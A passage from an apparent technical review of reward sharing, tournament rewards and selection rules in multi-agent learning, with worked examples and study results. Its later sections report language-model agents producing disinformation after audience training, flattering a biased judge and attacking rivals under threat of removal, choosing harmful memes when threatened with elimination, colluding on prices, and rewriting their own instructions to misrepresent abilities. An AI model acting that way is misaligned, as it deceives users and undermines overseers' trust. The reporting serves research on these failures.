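Sharing can also be unnecessary. In Externality Mushrooms, agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Sharing slightly lowered the total reward, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. The agents' problem was discovering this delayed benefit, and sharing only made their rewards noisier. Before choosing a share, a designer can check for a dilemma by replacing cooperative agents with selfish ones, one at a time, and seeing whether the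 replacements gain while the group loses.

A designer can also change the share during training. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) cites OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2 against other teams. Its developers gradually raised a "team spirit" setting from 0.3 to 1. Each agent's share of its own reward fell from 0.76 to 0.2, at which point the five agents split all rewards equally. The agents could learn basic skills from their own results before they were rewarded only for the team's.

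### Several small teams

Another way to share less is to share with fewer agents. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents in Cleanup into teams that split their rewards equally and had no stake in the other teams' results. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more than one team of six. Six agents rewarded individually did badly, as they usually do in Cleanup.

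The difference came from the number of cleaners. In the team of six, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, which was more cleaning than the river needed. When the six agents were split into smaller teams, two cleaned and four picked. Radke and colleagues conclude that agents learn useful roles more easily in small teams. The result also fits the findings on partial sharing, since an agent in a team of two keeps half of its own reward and is affected by only one teammate's luck.

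Small teams can still exploit each other. With three teams of two, one team typically did no cleaning and relied on the other two to clean. Rewards were more equal with two teams of three.

Radke and colleagues also worked out when teams make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired agents. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b. With a teammate, who shares its rewards, the agent gains (b − c)/2 by cooperating, while with an outsider it loses c. If it meets a teammate with probability ν, and doesn't know in advance whom it will meet, cooperation pays when

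ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With c = 1 and b = 5, the agent needs to meet teammates at least a third of the time for cooperation to be the better choice. In the experiment with five teams of six, agents met teammates only a fifth of the time and could see which team a partner belonged to, so defecting on outsiders should have been the better choice. With b = 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders anyway. With b = 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected on outsiders. The formula treats the other agents' behaviour as fixed, but the agents kept adapting to each other, which may explain why it underestimated cooperation when b was 5.

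### Letting agents learn how much to share

If the designer doesn't know which agents affect each other, the agents can search for suitable shares themselves. In D3C, each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own reward and controls the weights that divide that reward among the group. Occasionally it tries a small random change to the weights for a while. If its results get worse during the trial, it shifts its weights in the opposite direction, and if they improve, it leaves the weights alone. Sharing doesn't change the total reward, because agents can only pass on what they have earned.

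Gemp and colleagues derived the rule from the price of anarchy, which is the group's total cost in the worst stable outcome for selfish agents divided by the lowest possible total cost. In their traffic example, four drivers split evenly between two routes and each take 65 minutes. When a shortcut opens, every driver has a reason to use it, but the trip takes 80 minutes once all four do. Selfish learners ended up at 80 minutes, while drivers that could share their costs returned to nearly the best possible time.

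In Cleanup, D3C agents also earned a higher total reward than selfish agents. Agents trained on the group's total always split into three pickers and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing, whereas the D3C agents took turns and all earned something. In Coins, a game where picking up the other player's coins hurts that player, D3C came close to full cooperation. But the agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and their weights shifted toward their own rewards at the same time. A designer who needs steady cooperation would do better to hold the weights constant once training has found good ones.

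### How sharing mutes envy and guilt

Sharing also brings the agents' rewards closer together, which mutes envy and guilt in agents that compare rewards, though not in agents that compare payoffs. Take two agents whose rewards before sharing are rᵢ and rⱼ. Each receives the same amount from everyone else in the group, so those amounts cancel when we subtract one agent's reward from the other's. The gap after sharing is

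[s − (1 − s)/(n − 1)] · (rᵢ − rⱼ)

With two agents and s = 0.75, the factor is 0.5, which is why sharing turned payoffs of 10 and 6 into rewards of 9 and 7. With seven agents and s = 0.29, the factor is about 0.17, so a gap of 10 apples becomes a gap of 1.7 in reward. Envy and guilt shrink in proportion, and they disappear under a pure team reward, where the factor is zero. If s falls below 1/n, the factor turns negative, and the agent that picks the most apples gets the lowest reward.

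Sharing reduces guilt, but this doesn't necessarily weaken cooperation, because sharing also gives agents an incentive to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with s = 0.8, which is too high for sharing alone to work, an agent that defects on a cooperator receives 3.8 and the cooperator receives 0.2. The defector's utility is 3.8 − 3.6β, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation once the guilt weight β exceeds 0.22. Without sharing, β would have to exceed one third. Sharing therefore lowers the guilt weight needed for cooperation, even though each unit of that weight has less effect.

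Envy is different when it works through fines, as in Harvest. If the fines count towards the rewards that agents share, then with seven agents and s = 0.29, an agent that fires the beam also loses about 12 per cent of the 50 it takes from the target. Its total loss rises from 1 to about 6.2. Sharing therefore makes endless fining less likely, but it also weakens the policing that helped envious agents protect the apples.

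## Rewarding rank in a tournament

A designer can make agents compete by rewarding rank instead of having them share rewards. The standard theory of these contests comes from Lazear and Rosen, who assume that contestants care only about their own prize and effort. Envy would make the gap between the prizes matter more to contestants and guilt would make it matter less, but both are zero in the calculations that follow.

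### Effort and the prize gap

In Lazear and Rosen's basic model, two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a smaller loser's prize W₂, both fixed in advance. Each worker chooses an effort level μ, measured as average output, and luck moves the actual output up or down. Whoever produces more wins, by however little. If P is worker A's chance of winning and C(μ) is the cost of effort, A's expected utility is

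P · W₁ + (1 − P) · W₂ − C(μ)

P depends only on the difference between A's effort and B's. If one more unit of effort raises P by g, A keeps adding effort until

(W₁ − W₂) · g = C′(μ)

where C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Their level just determines whether it is worth taking part. Two workers with the same costs choose the same effort, so each wins half the time. If their luck is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then at equal effort

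g = 1 / (2σ√π)

Suppose agents A and B pick apples in separate orchards. Aiming for an average of μ apples subtracts μ²/20 from an agent's objective, perhaps as a penalty on computation, so aiming for one more apple lowers the objective by about μ/10. If an apple is worth 1 to the designer, each agent should aim for 10. If luck gives each agent's harvest a standard deviation of 5.64 apples, aiming for one more apple raises the agent's chance of winning by 0.05. A prize of 20 for the winner and nothing for the loser makes that apple worth 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the agent, so both agents aim for 10. Each receives an average reward of 10 and loses 5 to the penalty, the same as with an individual reward of 1 per apple.

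If luck doubles, effort has half the effect on the result and the designer needs a gap of 40. If luck halves, a gap of 10 should be enough, but the contest becomes unstable. Two agents that both aim for 10 apples would then win 5 on average and spend 5 on effort, for a net gain of zero. Either agent would do slightly better by doing nothing, because it would occasionally win by luck. Lazear and Rosen note that a stable level of effort exists only when luck matters enough.

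The size of the prize gap can also have no effect on training. Group-relative methods divide rewards by their standard deviation, so if the reward depends only on winning, a prize of 2 and a prize of 20 produce the same training signal. The gap matters only relative to other terms in the objective, such as the penalty for effort, and only if the designer adds those terms before normalising.

### What rank cancels and what it needs

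A frost that takes four apples from each orchard changes both payoffs but not their order. Rewarding rank therefore removes the effect of luck that all contestants share, but it adds the opponent's luck to an agent's own. In Lazear and Rosen's comparison, where each agent's individual luck has variance σ², the luck that affects the reward has variance 2σ² in a contest, and σ² plus the variance of the common luck under an individual reward. Rank is less noisy only if common luck varies more than individual luck.

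Rewarding rank also requires less measurement. A supervisor may be able to tell which of two managers did better without being able to measure either one's output. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why firms pay salespeople by output, which is easy to count, and make executives compete for promotion.

### Sabotage, collusion and hopeless contests

Because A's chance of winning depends on the difference in output, spoiling one of B's apples is worth as much to A as picking one. Suppose spoiling apples takes twice as much effort as picking them, so that spoiling s apples takes an effort of s²/10. Each agent then picks 10 apples and spoils 5 of the other's, so half the harvest is lost and each agent still wins half the time. Helping B pick one more apple lowers A's expected reward by 1, even if the help takes no effort.

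Envy motivated the agents described earlier to press a button that removed a richer partner's apples. A rank reward gives agents the same motive even if they have no envy.

Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, which is a strong assumption for agents that exchange messages. If A and B agree to pick nothing, each still gets 10 on average and saves the 5 it would have spent on effort. The agreement is hard to sustain in a single contest, because an agent that secretly aims for 7 apples wins about 81 per cent of the time. It is easier to sustain when the same agents meet repeatedly and can retaliate. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 work in which two market agents coordinated their prices using guidance from another language model.

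Both agents make less effort when one has an advantage. Suppose A's orchard yields 10 more apples than B's for the same effort. Because A will probably win anyway, one more apple from either agent is less likely to change the result, and both aim for about 4.6 apples instead of 10. Lazear and Rosen show that a handicap can restore efficient effort if the designer knows the size of the advantage. Here, adding 10 apples to B's count before comparing the two would bring both agents back to 10.

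A fixed standard avoids most of these problems. In the example, a prize of about 14 for picking at least 10 apples produces the same effort as the contest. B's harvest no longer affects A's reward, so A has no reason to spoil it and loses nothing by helping. But the designer gives up the protection against common luck and has to know what standard to set.

### Ranking answers from one model

In language-model training, "tournament" also often means ranking several answers that one model has written to the same question. The answers can't help or harm each other, because the model writes each one without seeing the rest. Envy and guilt don't apply either, because there is no second agent whose payoff could be compared with the first's. Sabotage, collusion and concern for others' payoffs matter only when separate agents act in the same environment.

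Ranking sampled answers helps mainly by replacing scores with comparisons. Here too, cancelling common luck is a lesser benefit, because group-relative methods already remove the effect of a hard question or a generous judge by subtracting the group's average. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended tasks such as travel planning, which have no answer key, so another language model has to judge the results. As the trained model improved, its answers received similar scores, often between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers.

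Normalisation makes this noise worse. Suppose four answers score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. The first has an advantage of about −1.4. If the judge happens to give it 0.86, its advantage becomes +1, and training encourages the answer instead of discouraging it.

ArenaRL instead asks the judge which of two answers is better. The judge also reads the reasoning and tool use behind each answer, and compares the pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues tried five tournament formats on groups of eight answers. The last column gives the trained model's win rate against reference answers on 250 travel-planning tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 16.4 per cent.

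| Format | How it ranks the answers | Comparisons for 8 answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Compares each answer with one reference answer from the same model | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Pairs answers with equal records for a few rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Removes an answer after two losses, starting from random pairs | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Uses the anchor format to seed the answers, then removes each after one loss | 14 | 32.5% |
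| Round robin | Compares every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding works because it keeps good answers from meeting early. In a random draw, the two best answers may meet in the first round, and the loser then ranks below weaker answers that had easier opponents. A seeded tournament used half as many comparisons as the full round robin and gave nearly the same result.

In the main travel test, ArenaRL's win rate was 41.8 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for a standard group-relative method that scored each answer separately. But the baseline's judge received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's also received the reasoning and tool use. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from ranking.

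Ranking also discards how much the answers differ in quality. ArenaRL gives the best answer a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the others evenly spaced rewards in between. After normalisation, the best of eight answers always has an advantage of about 1.5, whether it is far better than the rest or almost identical to them.

### Ranking methods from August and September 2026

A judge can contradict itself by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by repeating each comparison and counting votes. Suppose A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. The method accepts the clearest preferences first, which puts A above B and B above C, and overrules the narrow vote for C over A. Each answer's reward is the number of answers ranked below it, so A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0.

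Once the contradictions are removed from a complete ranking, win counts are evenly spaced and contain the same information as the ranks, so they probably don't show how much better one answer is than another. Wang and colleagues argue that win counts do show this.

The model trained with RRC scored 41.3 per cent on AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, compared with 35.8 per cent when the reward was the judge's probability of preferring an answer. A second version compares each answer with a small set of reference answers instead of the other samples, which takes fewer calls when the group is large. Because the references are fixed, an answer's reward doesn't depend on which other answers the model wrote, at least until the training method normalises the rewards.

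Both ArenaRL and RRC discard the judged answers after each update. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of them as a scale for later answers to the same question. The scale starts with four old answers in order of quality, which leave five intervals. The judge places each new answer in an interval, using one call per answer, and then ranks the answers that landed in the same interval. With q as an answer's position from the bottom, starting at 0, and G answers in the group, the reward is

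−1 + 2q / (G − 1)

With eight answers, the rewards run from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.29. As the model improves, new answers that beat every answer on the scale extend it upwards, and the method drops old answers that no longer have new ones nearby.

RankBuffer gives a cleaner estimate of how much ranking helps, since every method in its comparison used the same judge, questions and number of training steps. It averaged 57.3 over four benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best of five methods that score answers separately. It nearly matched the stronger version of RRC with less than half the judge tokens. Without ranking within intervals, the average fell to 54.3, so most of the gain depended on separating answers of similar quality. The same model judged answers in training and in the final tests, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to that judge's preferences.

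### Training on an audience's choices

Ranking a model's sampled answers can still teach it to do harm if the judge rewards harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The model then trained on the message most readers preferred. A variant also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

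After training, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows some of the results for the variant with comments. The second column shows how often readers chose the trained model over the original, and 50 per cent means no change.

| Model and task | Chosen over the original | Type of harm | Before | After |
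|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou attribute this to competition, but the messages compared in training came from the same model, and neither could affect the other. A single company with no rivals would get the same result by training a model on its customers' choices. The more likely cause is that the readers saw the two messages but not the product description, so they could not tell when a detail was invented. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the description did not mention silicone.

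Even that explanation doesn't cover every case. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but readers preferred its pitches to the original model's only 50.1 per cent of the time. Because the extra falsehoods came with almost no gain in reader preference, at least some of them may be a side effect of the fine-tuning.

### Debates with only one winner

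Agents that can read and answer each other are in a tournament in Lazear and Rosen's sense. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put four leading models of the time in a multi-round debate. In the competitive version, they told the models in the prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They did not train the models on the results.

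Another model scored each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, which together make up the over-competition score. Quality means accuracy for the search questions and factual correctness for the other two tasks. Topic shift is how often the answers drifted from the question over the rounds.

| Task | Version of the debate | Quality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
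|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Competitive | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Competitive with fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Competitive | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Competitive with fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Competitive | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
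| | Competitive with fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

Competition did the most damage on the tasks without a single right answer, where agents could boast and attack without an obvious error exposing them.

The fair judge was another model that scored every proposal after each round, using criteria such as correctness and clarity, and suggested improvements. It reduced over-competition on all three tasks and recovered some of the lost factual quality on the open-ended ones. But accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. The main comparison does not include an ordinary debate with a judge, so it is unclear whether the judge would also lower accuracy without competition.

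When the judge instead favoured particular agents regardless of quality, several models began to flatter it. In another version, the agents voted on which proposal was worst. This also reduced over-competition, and the votes roughly matched the models' standing on a public leaderboard, so the agents seem to have voted mostly on quality. But as agents were eliminated, the remaining ones increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves. Voting is an easy way to lower a rival's rank, and the theory predicts that contestants will use it.

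The prompt combined rank with a threat of removal, so the debates don't show which of the two changed the agents' behaviour.

### A tournament that the least harmful agents won

Sakib, Haque and colleagues separated some of these influences in *MemeEconomy* (November 2026). In each round, an agent read about a news event, chose a meme and decided which online community to post it in. Posts earned karma, a count of approval. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented invented claims as fact, and the prompt warned that moderators might remove them.

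Ten models then played at once, each knowing the others' karma. Posting in the same community as another agent lowered the reward.

| Final place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
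| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The three least harmful agents finished on top and the two most harmful finished last, although the order in between was mixed.

The scoring rules largely explain this result. A meme with base value b earned 6b in the right community. A harmful one had a 30 per cent chance of removal, which cost 4b, so its expected value was

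0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but the best harmful meme was worth only about half as much, on average, as the best high-quality humorous meme, and it was worth less in all 98 events. The agents didn't know these values, and many apparently expected shocking content to score well. Ability also affected the standings, since the two Gemma models were among the weakest at describing the events correctly in separate single-agent tests.

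In the same single-agent tests, Sakib and colleagues also set a karma target and told each model that it would be eliminated if it missed the target. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. In a follow-up with three models, they varied the parts of the prompt separately. Orders to maximise karma aggressively, threatening language and a higher target each had no clear effect, but the elimination rule raised harmful choices by 9 points even when it was worded calmly. The rule depended on a fixed target rather than on rank, so a fixed standard can also encourage harm when failing to meet it means removal.

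Penalties did little to deter the agents. In the tournament, they chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent of the time after a round without one. This comparison makes penalties look less effective than they were, because the agents that posted the most harmful memes also had the most removals. Stronger evidence comes from a separate test, in which raising the stated chance of removal from 30 to 50 per cent did not reduce harmful choices.

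### Why harm won in one study and lost in another

In both the debate and meme experiments, a threat of elimination makes prompted models behave worse. The studies differ mainly in whether bad behaviour is rewarded. El and Zou's readers could neither check claims nor penalise false ones, so an appealing false claim could only help. In the meme market, moderation made harmful posts a losing choice. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a case closer to El and Zou's, in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, began to misrepresent their abilities and so won more contracts.

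The studies also differ in training. El and Zou's models were trained on what readers chose, whereas the meme agents guessed what would be rewarded and their weights never changed. If a designer trained the meme agents on karma, they should gradually learn to avoid harmful memes, because those memes earn less. But the same training would teach them to post harmful memes if moderators rarely intervened. Sakib and colleagues calculate that harmful memes become competitive in a typical event once the chance of removal falls below about 9 per cent.

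## Choosing opponents and selecting winners in self-play

Tournament prizes are rewards within a match. Training by competition also needs a rule between matches for choosing the learner's next opponent and deciding which agents the designer keeps or copies. This rule can favor different behavior than the rewards do. Agents may earn an individual reward for every apple, but if the designer copies whichever agent finished furthest ahead, the agents that spread will be those good at finishing ahead.

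A rule that only picks opponents changes the situations an agent learns from, but the agent's own reward still determines what it learns to do in them. Replacing some agents with copies of others works as a second objective, which can favour behaviour that the reward within a match discourages.

### Past opponents and leagues

In plain self-play, an agent trains against the latest copy of itself, so its opponent is always about as skilled as it is. But because the agent only has to beat its most recent version, it can forget how to handle older strategies. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this strategy collapse. They built OpenAI Five, the team of Dota 2 agents mentioned earlier, which beat the world champions in 2019.

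OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past ones. Each past version had a score q and was chosen with probability proportional to e^q, so a version whose score was 1 lower than another's appeared about 37 per cent as often. A past version's score fell when the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the current agent lost. The selection therefore shifted towards past versions that could still win.

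AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a larger pool of this kind, called a league, which also included agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites the AlphaStar work for the finding that agents can do well against recent versions of themselves but badly against older ones. Past versions can also be useful without playing an ordinary match. In *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to tell reference answers from answers written by its three latest versions.

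### Elo ratings in a Formula 1 simulator

A league needs a way to rank its members. The Elo system, which comes from chess, raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, with a larger gain for beating a stronger opponent. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo ratings to train agents that race against one rival and choose their car's fuel and battery use, pit stops and tyres lap by lap.

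The learner starts from a policy trained to race alone, which is also its first opponent. The system saves a copy of the learner whenever the learner's rating exceeds the best saved agent's by 10 points and at least 50 races have passed since the last copy. Before each race, it draws an opponent at random from the top-rated agents. The final four agents had ratings of 1,970, 970, 946 and 914. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 1,000 points means winning about 99.7 per cent of the time, and the top agent beat all three others.

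Fieni and colleagues chose Elo because reward alone was a poor measure of skill. A slow agent can beat a faster one if it starts ahead. But a single rating can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a league has such cycles, keeping only the top-rated agents may remove the one opponent that exposes a weakness.

A separate reward applies within the race. On every lap, the agent gains the number of seconds by which it leads or loses the number by which it trails, and the winner gets a bonus at the end. Fieni and colleagues report that a reward for winning alone made training unstable and led agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. One car's lead is the other's deficit, so the lap rewards cancel and the two agents' totals always add up to the bonus, although the paper describes the reward as non-zero-sum. Slowing the rival by a second is still worth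 as much as gaining one, so the improvement over rewarding only the win more likely came from giving the agents feedback on every lap.

Rewarding only the win can work. In a small test by Berner and colleagues, Dota 2 agents trained only on wins and losses learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though they needed much more practice than agents with detailed rewards.

### How selection by relative success breeds spite

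In the Formula 1 system, Elo ratings affect only which opponents the learner meets. If a designer instead replaces low-rated agents with copies of high-rated ones, the population is optimised for relative success. Harming a rival can then improve an agent's chance of being copied, even when it adds nothing to the agent's own reward.

Suppose the designer compares n agents and keeps those with the largest lead over the average rival. An agent can do something that costs it 1 and costs one rival c. Its own payoff falls by 1, and the average of the other n − 1 agents falls by c/(n − 1), so its lead changes by

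−1 + c/(n − 1)

The act raises the agent's lead when c exceeds n − 1. With two agents, the rival has to lose more than 1, so an act that reduces the rival's payoff by 3 raises the lead by 2. With five agents, the rival has to lose more than 4, so the same act changes the lead by −1 + 3/4 = −0.25. The fining beam in Harvest easily meets this condition. It reduces the user's payoff by 1 and the target's by 50, which raises the user's lead by 11.5 in a group of five.

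Selecting agents by their lead also works against generosity. If an agent raises a rival's payoff by h without changing its own, its lead falls by h/(n − 1), so agents that help in this way tend to disappear.

Keeping only the top-ranked agent can reward spite even below this threshold. Suppose that in a group of five the leader has a payoff of 10, another agent has 9 and the rest have less than 7. If the second agent gives up 1 to lower the leader's payoff by 3, it ranks first with 8 to the leader's 7, even though its lead over the average rival has shrunk.

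Biologists reached the same condition by studying which strategies survive selection. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant can't displace once everyone uses it. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea from infinite populations to finite ones. The harm one mutant does has no effect on the average payoff in an infinite population, but in a population of n it lowers the average of the other n − 1 members. If they all compete in one contest, a mutant that gives up 1 unit of payoff to take c from one of them ends up ahead of their average when c exceeds n − 1. A stable strategy in such a population is therefore the one that agents would choose if each maximised the simple relative reward described earlier, its own payoff minus the average of the others', even if no agent ever received that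 reward.

The relevant n is the number of agents competing for the same place, which may be much smaller than the population. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) points out that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition without stating it. Suppose a designer trains 50 agents in matches of five. If the best agent in each match survives, n is 5. If the designer compares payoffs across the whole population, n is 50, and giving up 1 unit of payoff to harm a rival is worthwhile only if the rival loses more than 49.

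### Spite in pairwise contests

With pairwise selection, spite can take over even in an infinite population. In Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, agents meet in random pairs, and the one that does worse may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability that increases with the difference in their payoffs.

They use the Hawk–Dove game, in which two agents contest a resource worth V. Two doves split it, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. With V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, each hawk loses 0.1 on average.

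Standard models of evolution compare a strategy's average payoff with the population's. Hawks then spread until they make up V/C of the population, or two thirds, because beyond that point they meet each other too often to do better than average. If selection depends only on the result of each pair, this limit disappears. A dove that meets a hawk does worse and may switch. Two hawks that meet do equally badly, so neither switches, and the cost of fighting never counts against hawks.

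Morgan and Steiglitz also mixed the two rules, with a weight k on the pairwise result. The stable share of hawks is then

(V/C) · (1 + k)/(1 − k)

until it reaches 1. Their simulations with 1,000 agents matched the formula. The last column follows from the payoffs. A population of doves would average 0.2.

| Weight on the pairwise result (k) | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
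| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

A weight of only k = 0.2 turns every agent into a hawk. It has the same effect as giving every agent an envy parameter of α = 0.25 and a guilt parameter of β = −0.25, which is a mild form of status seeking.

Group size can be converted into the same weight. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) gives a formula by C. Hilbe for selection within random groups of N agents, which works out to k = 1/(N − 1). In this Hawk–Dove game, hawks therefore take over completely in groups of six or fewer but level off at 815 out of 1,000 in groups of eleven.

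Karev then asks whether spite would survive if populations with different values of k competed. The population with no spite won in one prisoner's dilemma, and the most spiteful population won in another. The winners differed because, once everyone defects, each agent's score is its payoff multiplied by 1 − k. That score is highest at k = 0 if the payoff for mutual defection is 1, and at k = 1 if the payoff is −2. Subtracting the same constant from every payoff can therefore reverse the result without changing the dilemma, so the result is weak evidence of which tasks are prone to spite.

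### Selection rules that preserve concern for others

Selection can also produce agents that care about each other. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved this concern instead of specifying it with a formula. They trained 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest, five at a time. Each agent maximized its own reward plus the output of a small "reward network" that took everyone's recent rewards as input. Reinforcement learning trained the agents' policies, while an evolutionary procedure copied and mutated the more successful reward networks on a slower timescale. The researchers compared several rules for matching and selection.

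| Matching | Reward network | Selection of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, slightly better in Harvest |
| Similar agents together | None | – | Same as random matching |
| Similar agents together | One per agent | The agent's own return | High in both games |
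| Random | One shared by all five players | The group's total return | High in both games |

With random matching and individual selection, an agent whose network made it clean the river did worse than the agents that ate the apples, so its network died out.

Matching similar agents changes who benefits from cooperation. Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks, so cleaners mostly met other cleaners. This requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which few tasks provide. In Cleanup, they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than average, a measure that would also include agents that were bad at finding apples.

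The shared reward network needed no such measure, because all five players in an episode had the same one and none could gain an advantage by caring less than the others. Selection among reward networks depended only on the group's total return, and an act that lowers a player's own return by 1 and another player's by c lowers that total by 1 + c. The policies still competed on individual returns. These groups did about as well as the inequity-averse agents that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

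In Cleanup, a very simple evolved network was enough. Wang and colleagues interpreted it as rewarding an agent when other agents received rewards. Harvest required a network with two components of opposite sign, perhaps to restrain agents that picked too much. This difference fits the earlier finding that guilt helps in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

### Teams that compete with each other

Competition and concern for others can also coexist if agents share rewards with teammates and compete with another team. OpenAI Five did this with its team spirit setting, τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ, the five heroes on its team earn ρ̄ on average and the five enemies earn ē on average, its reward is

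(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄ − ē

Suppose one hero earns 10, its teammates earn nothing and the enemies average 3. At τ = 0.3 the hero gets 7 + 0.6 − 3 = 4.6 and each teammate gets −2.4. At τ = 1 all five get −1.

Sharing within the team also changes how much harm to the enemy is worth relative to a hero's own loss. If a hero gives up 1 unit of individual reward to make one enemy lose c, its final reward changes by −(1 − τ + τ/5) + c/5, where the expression in brackets is the share of its individual reward that the hero keeps.

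| Team spirit (τ) | Retained share | Enemy loss above which giving up 1 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

At full team spirit, the threshold is the same as for two agents playing alone. The ten heroes act as two players, each willing to lose 1 unit of reward to make the other lose more than 1. The designer wants this in Dota 2 because only one team can win, but it would be a drawback in a game where the teams could also help each other.

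Berner and colleagues used short test runs to check whether low team spirit (τ) helps early in training. Agents with τ = 0 improved fastest at the very beginning, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best late in training but did not test this separately. The original ten-month run ended at τ = 1. In a second run from scratch, they began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after about 13 days, and the agents reached the original's skill before the planned rise to 1. Raising τ to 1 may therefore have been unnecessary, although the second run also benefited from other lessons learned in the first.

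They also tried picking τ at random for each game and telling the agents its value, hoping the agents would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. They soon decided it wasn't helping and stopped.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues tested how self-play affects language models in games that are partly competitive and partly cooperative. Each agent received only its own payoff, with no bonus for beating the other. One of the three games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. In another, the agents split several kinds of items without talking.

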